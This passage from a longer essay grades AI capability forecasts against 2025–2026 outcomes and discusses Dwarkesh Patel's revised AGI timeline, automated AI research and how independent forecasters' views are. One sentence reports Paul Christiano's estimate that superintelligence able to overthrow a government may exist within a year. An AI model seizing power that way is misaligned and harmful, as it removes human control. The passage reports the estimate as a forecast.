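Optimists have made plenty of mistakes too. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. Five had come due by September 2026, and only one of those was correct. It was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did in 2025 with a score of 35 out of 42. Dario Amodei wrongly predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, and Elon Musk wrongly predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site also marks as wrong Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

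Amodei's forecast later came true at his own company. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that when the head of an AI company predicts something will happen within six months, it tends to happen in six to eighteen months.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, did better than most forecasts. In its scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while in reality Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But its authors estimate that events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Benaich's annual report rated two of its own ten predictions for the past year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

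Most numerical forecasts turned out too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it passed that score a year early. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year, the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

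Forecasters were furthest off about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

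Of the two scorecards, the Ledger collects bold claims by famous people, often about AI replacing workers or surpassing everyone, while Todd's mostly checks forecasts of test scores and revenue. Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve at well-defined tasks and how much customers would pay for it. The optimists were wrong mainly in assuming that such improvements would soon make AI an independent worker. Premise 2 of the head-start argument also depends on that step, and the fact that test scores beat forecasts doesn't establish it.

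### Why Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel was among the best-known doubters of that step. In a 2025 interview with Limitless Podcast, he suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. That December he still thought human-like continual learning was at least five years away. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

In November he announced that he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites progress in mathematics as a major reason. He argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Toby Ord had objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking profound questions. Patel replies that companies don't need profound questions, only changes that measurably improve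 a model. He also describes AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

His other evidence comes from inside the companies. METR spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Over one summer at OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day.

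Patel still holds his earlier objection. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that models are still worse than people at almost everything and that they learn poorly, which makes them less useful at work. He says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and thinks this would lead to a more general system.

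GPT-3 came out in 2020, so that would mean about six times the average pace since then, whereas METR found a doubling over the past year. More importantly, faster progress helps only with abilities that are improving. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, and the score would still have been zero if GPT-5 had arrived six times as fast. Kokotajlo expects such limitations to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research, but that is a prediction about what the research will find.

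Patel proposes to guide automated research with measures that don't depend on how a system works, such as how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. ARC-AGI-3 already measures something similar, and the leading models passed it without gaining continual learning. Cindy Wu, a critic Patel quotes, argues that defining the right measures is most of the work of making AGI. Measures that take a long time, such as how well a system learns an occupation, would also slow the research.

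Patel's new forecast is therefore less favourable to language models than it appears. He now considers early AGI more likely, but the automated researchers might reach it by inventing another learning algorithm. He gives no separate probability for that outcome.

### Who makes the forecasts and what they leave out

People who agree to forecast AGI have usually thought about it more than most researchers, and they may have entered the field because they expected it soon. Many also have money at stake. Legg, Hassabis and Erdil all work for a company that sells language models, and Benaich invests in AI. But Erdil's caution shows that an employer doesn't determine a forecast, and Todd found that company leaders' predictions were only slightly too optimistic.

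The forecasts are also not independent. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, worked with Patel on much of his November essay. Patel had also been debating the question with podcast guests, including Paul Christiano. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. When several people in this group move their dates forward after the same mathematical proofs, their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

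Hardly anyone forecasts which paradigm will reach AGI first. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the few who do, gives language models about a 65% chance if AGI comes before 2035. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are a poor substitute. Erdil's median of 2040, for example, falls well inside Byrnes's range but is compatible with either paradigm getting there first. A forecast of 2028 favours language models more clearly, unless language models first develop the algorithm that replaces them.

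*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a forum post, suggests forecasting each missing ability separately, such as continual learning, planning and the generation of new ideas. Its author guesses that most people would then predict later dates for general intelligence. If five abilities each had an independent 80% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of having all five would be only 33%. The chance would be higher if one advance supplied several of them. Forecasters could also say whether they expect developers to add each ability to language models or to need a different core algorithm. Their answers would give a direct estimate of how likely language models are to reach general intelligence first.
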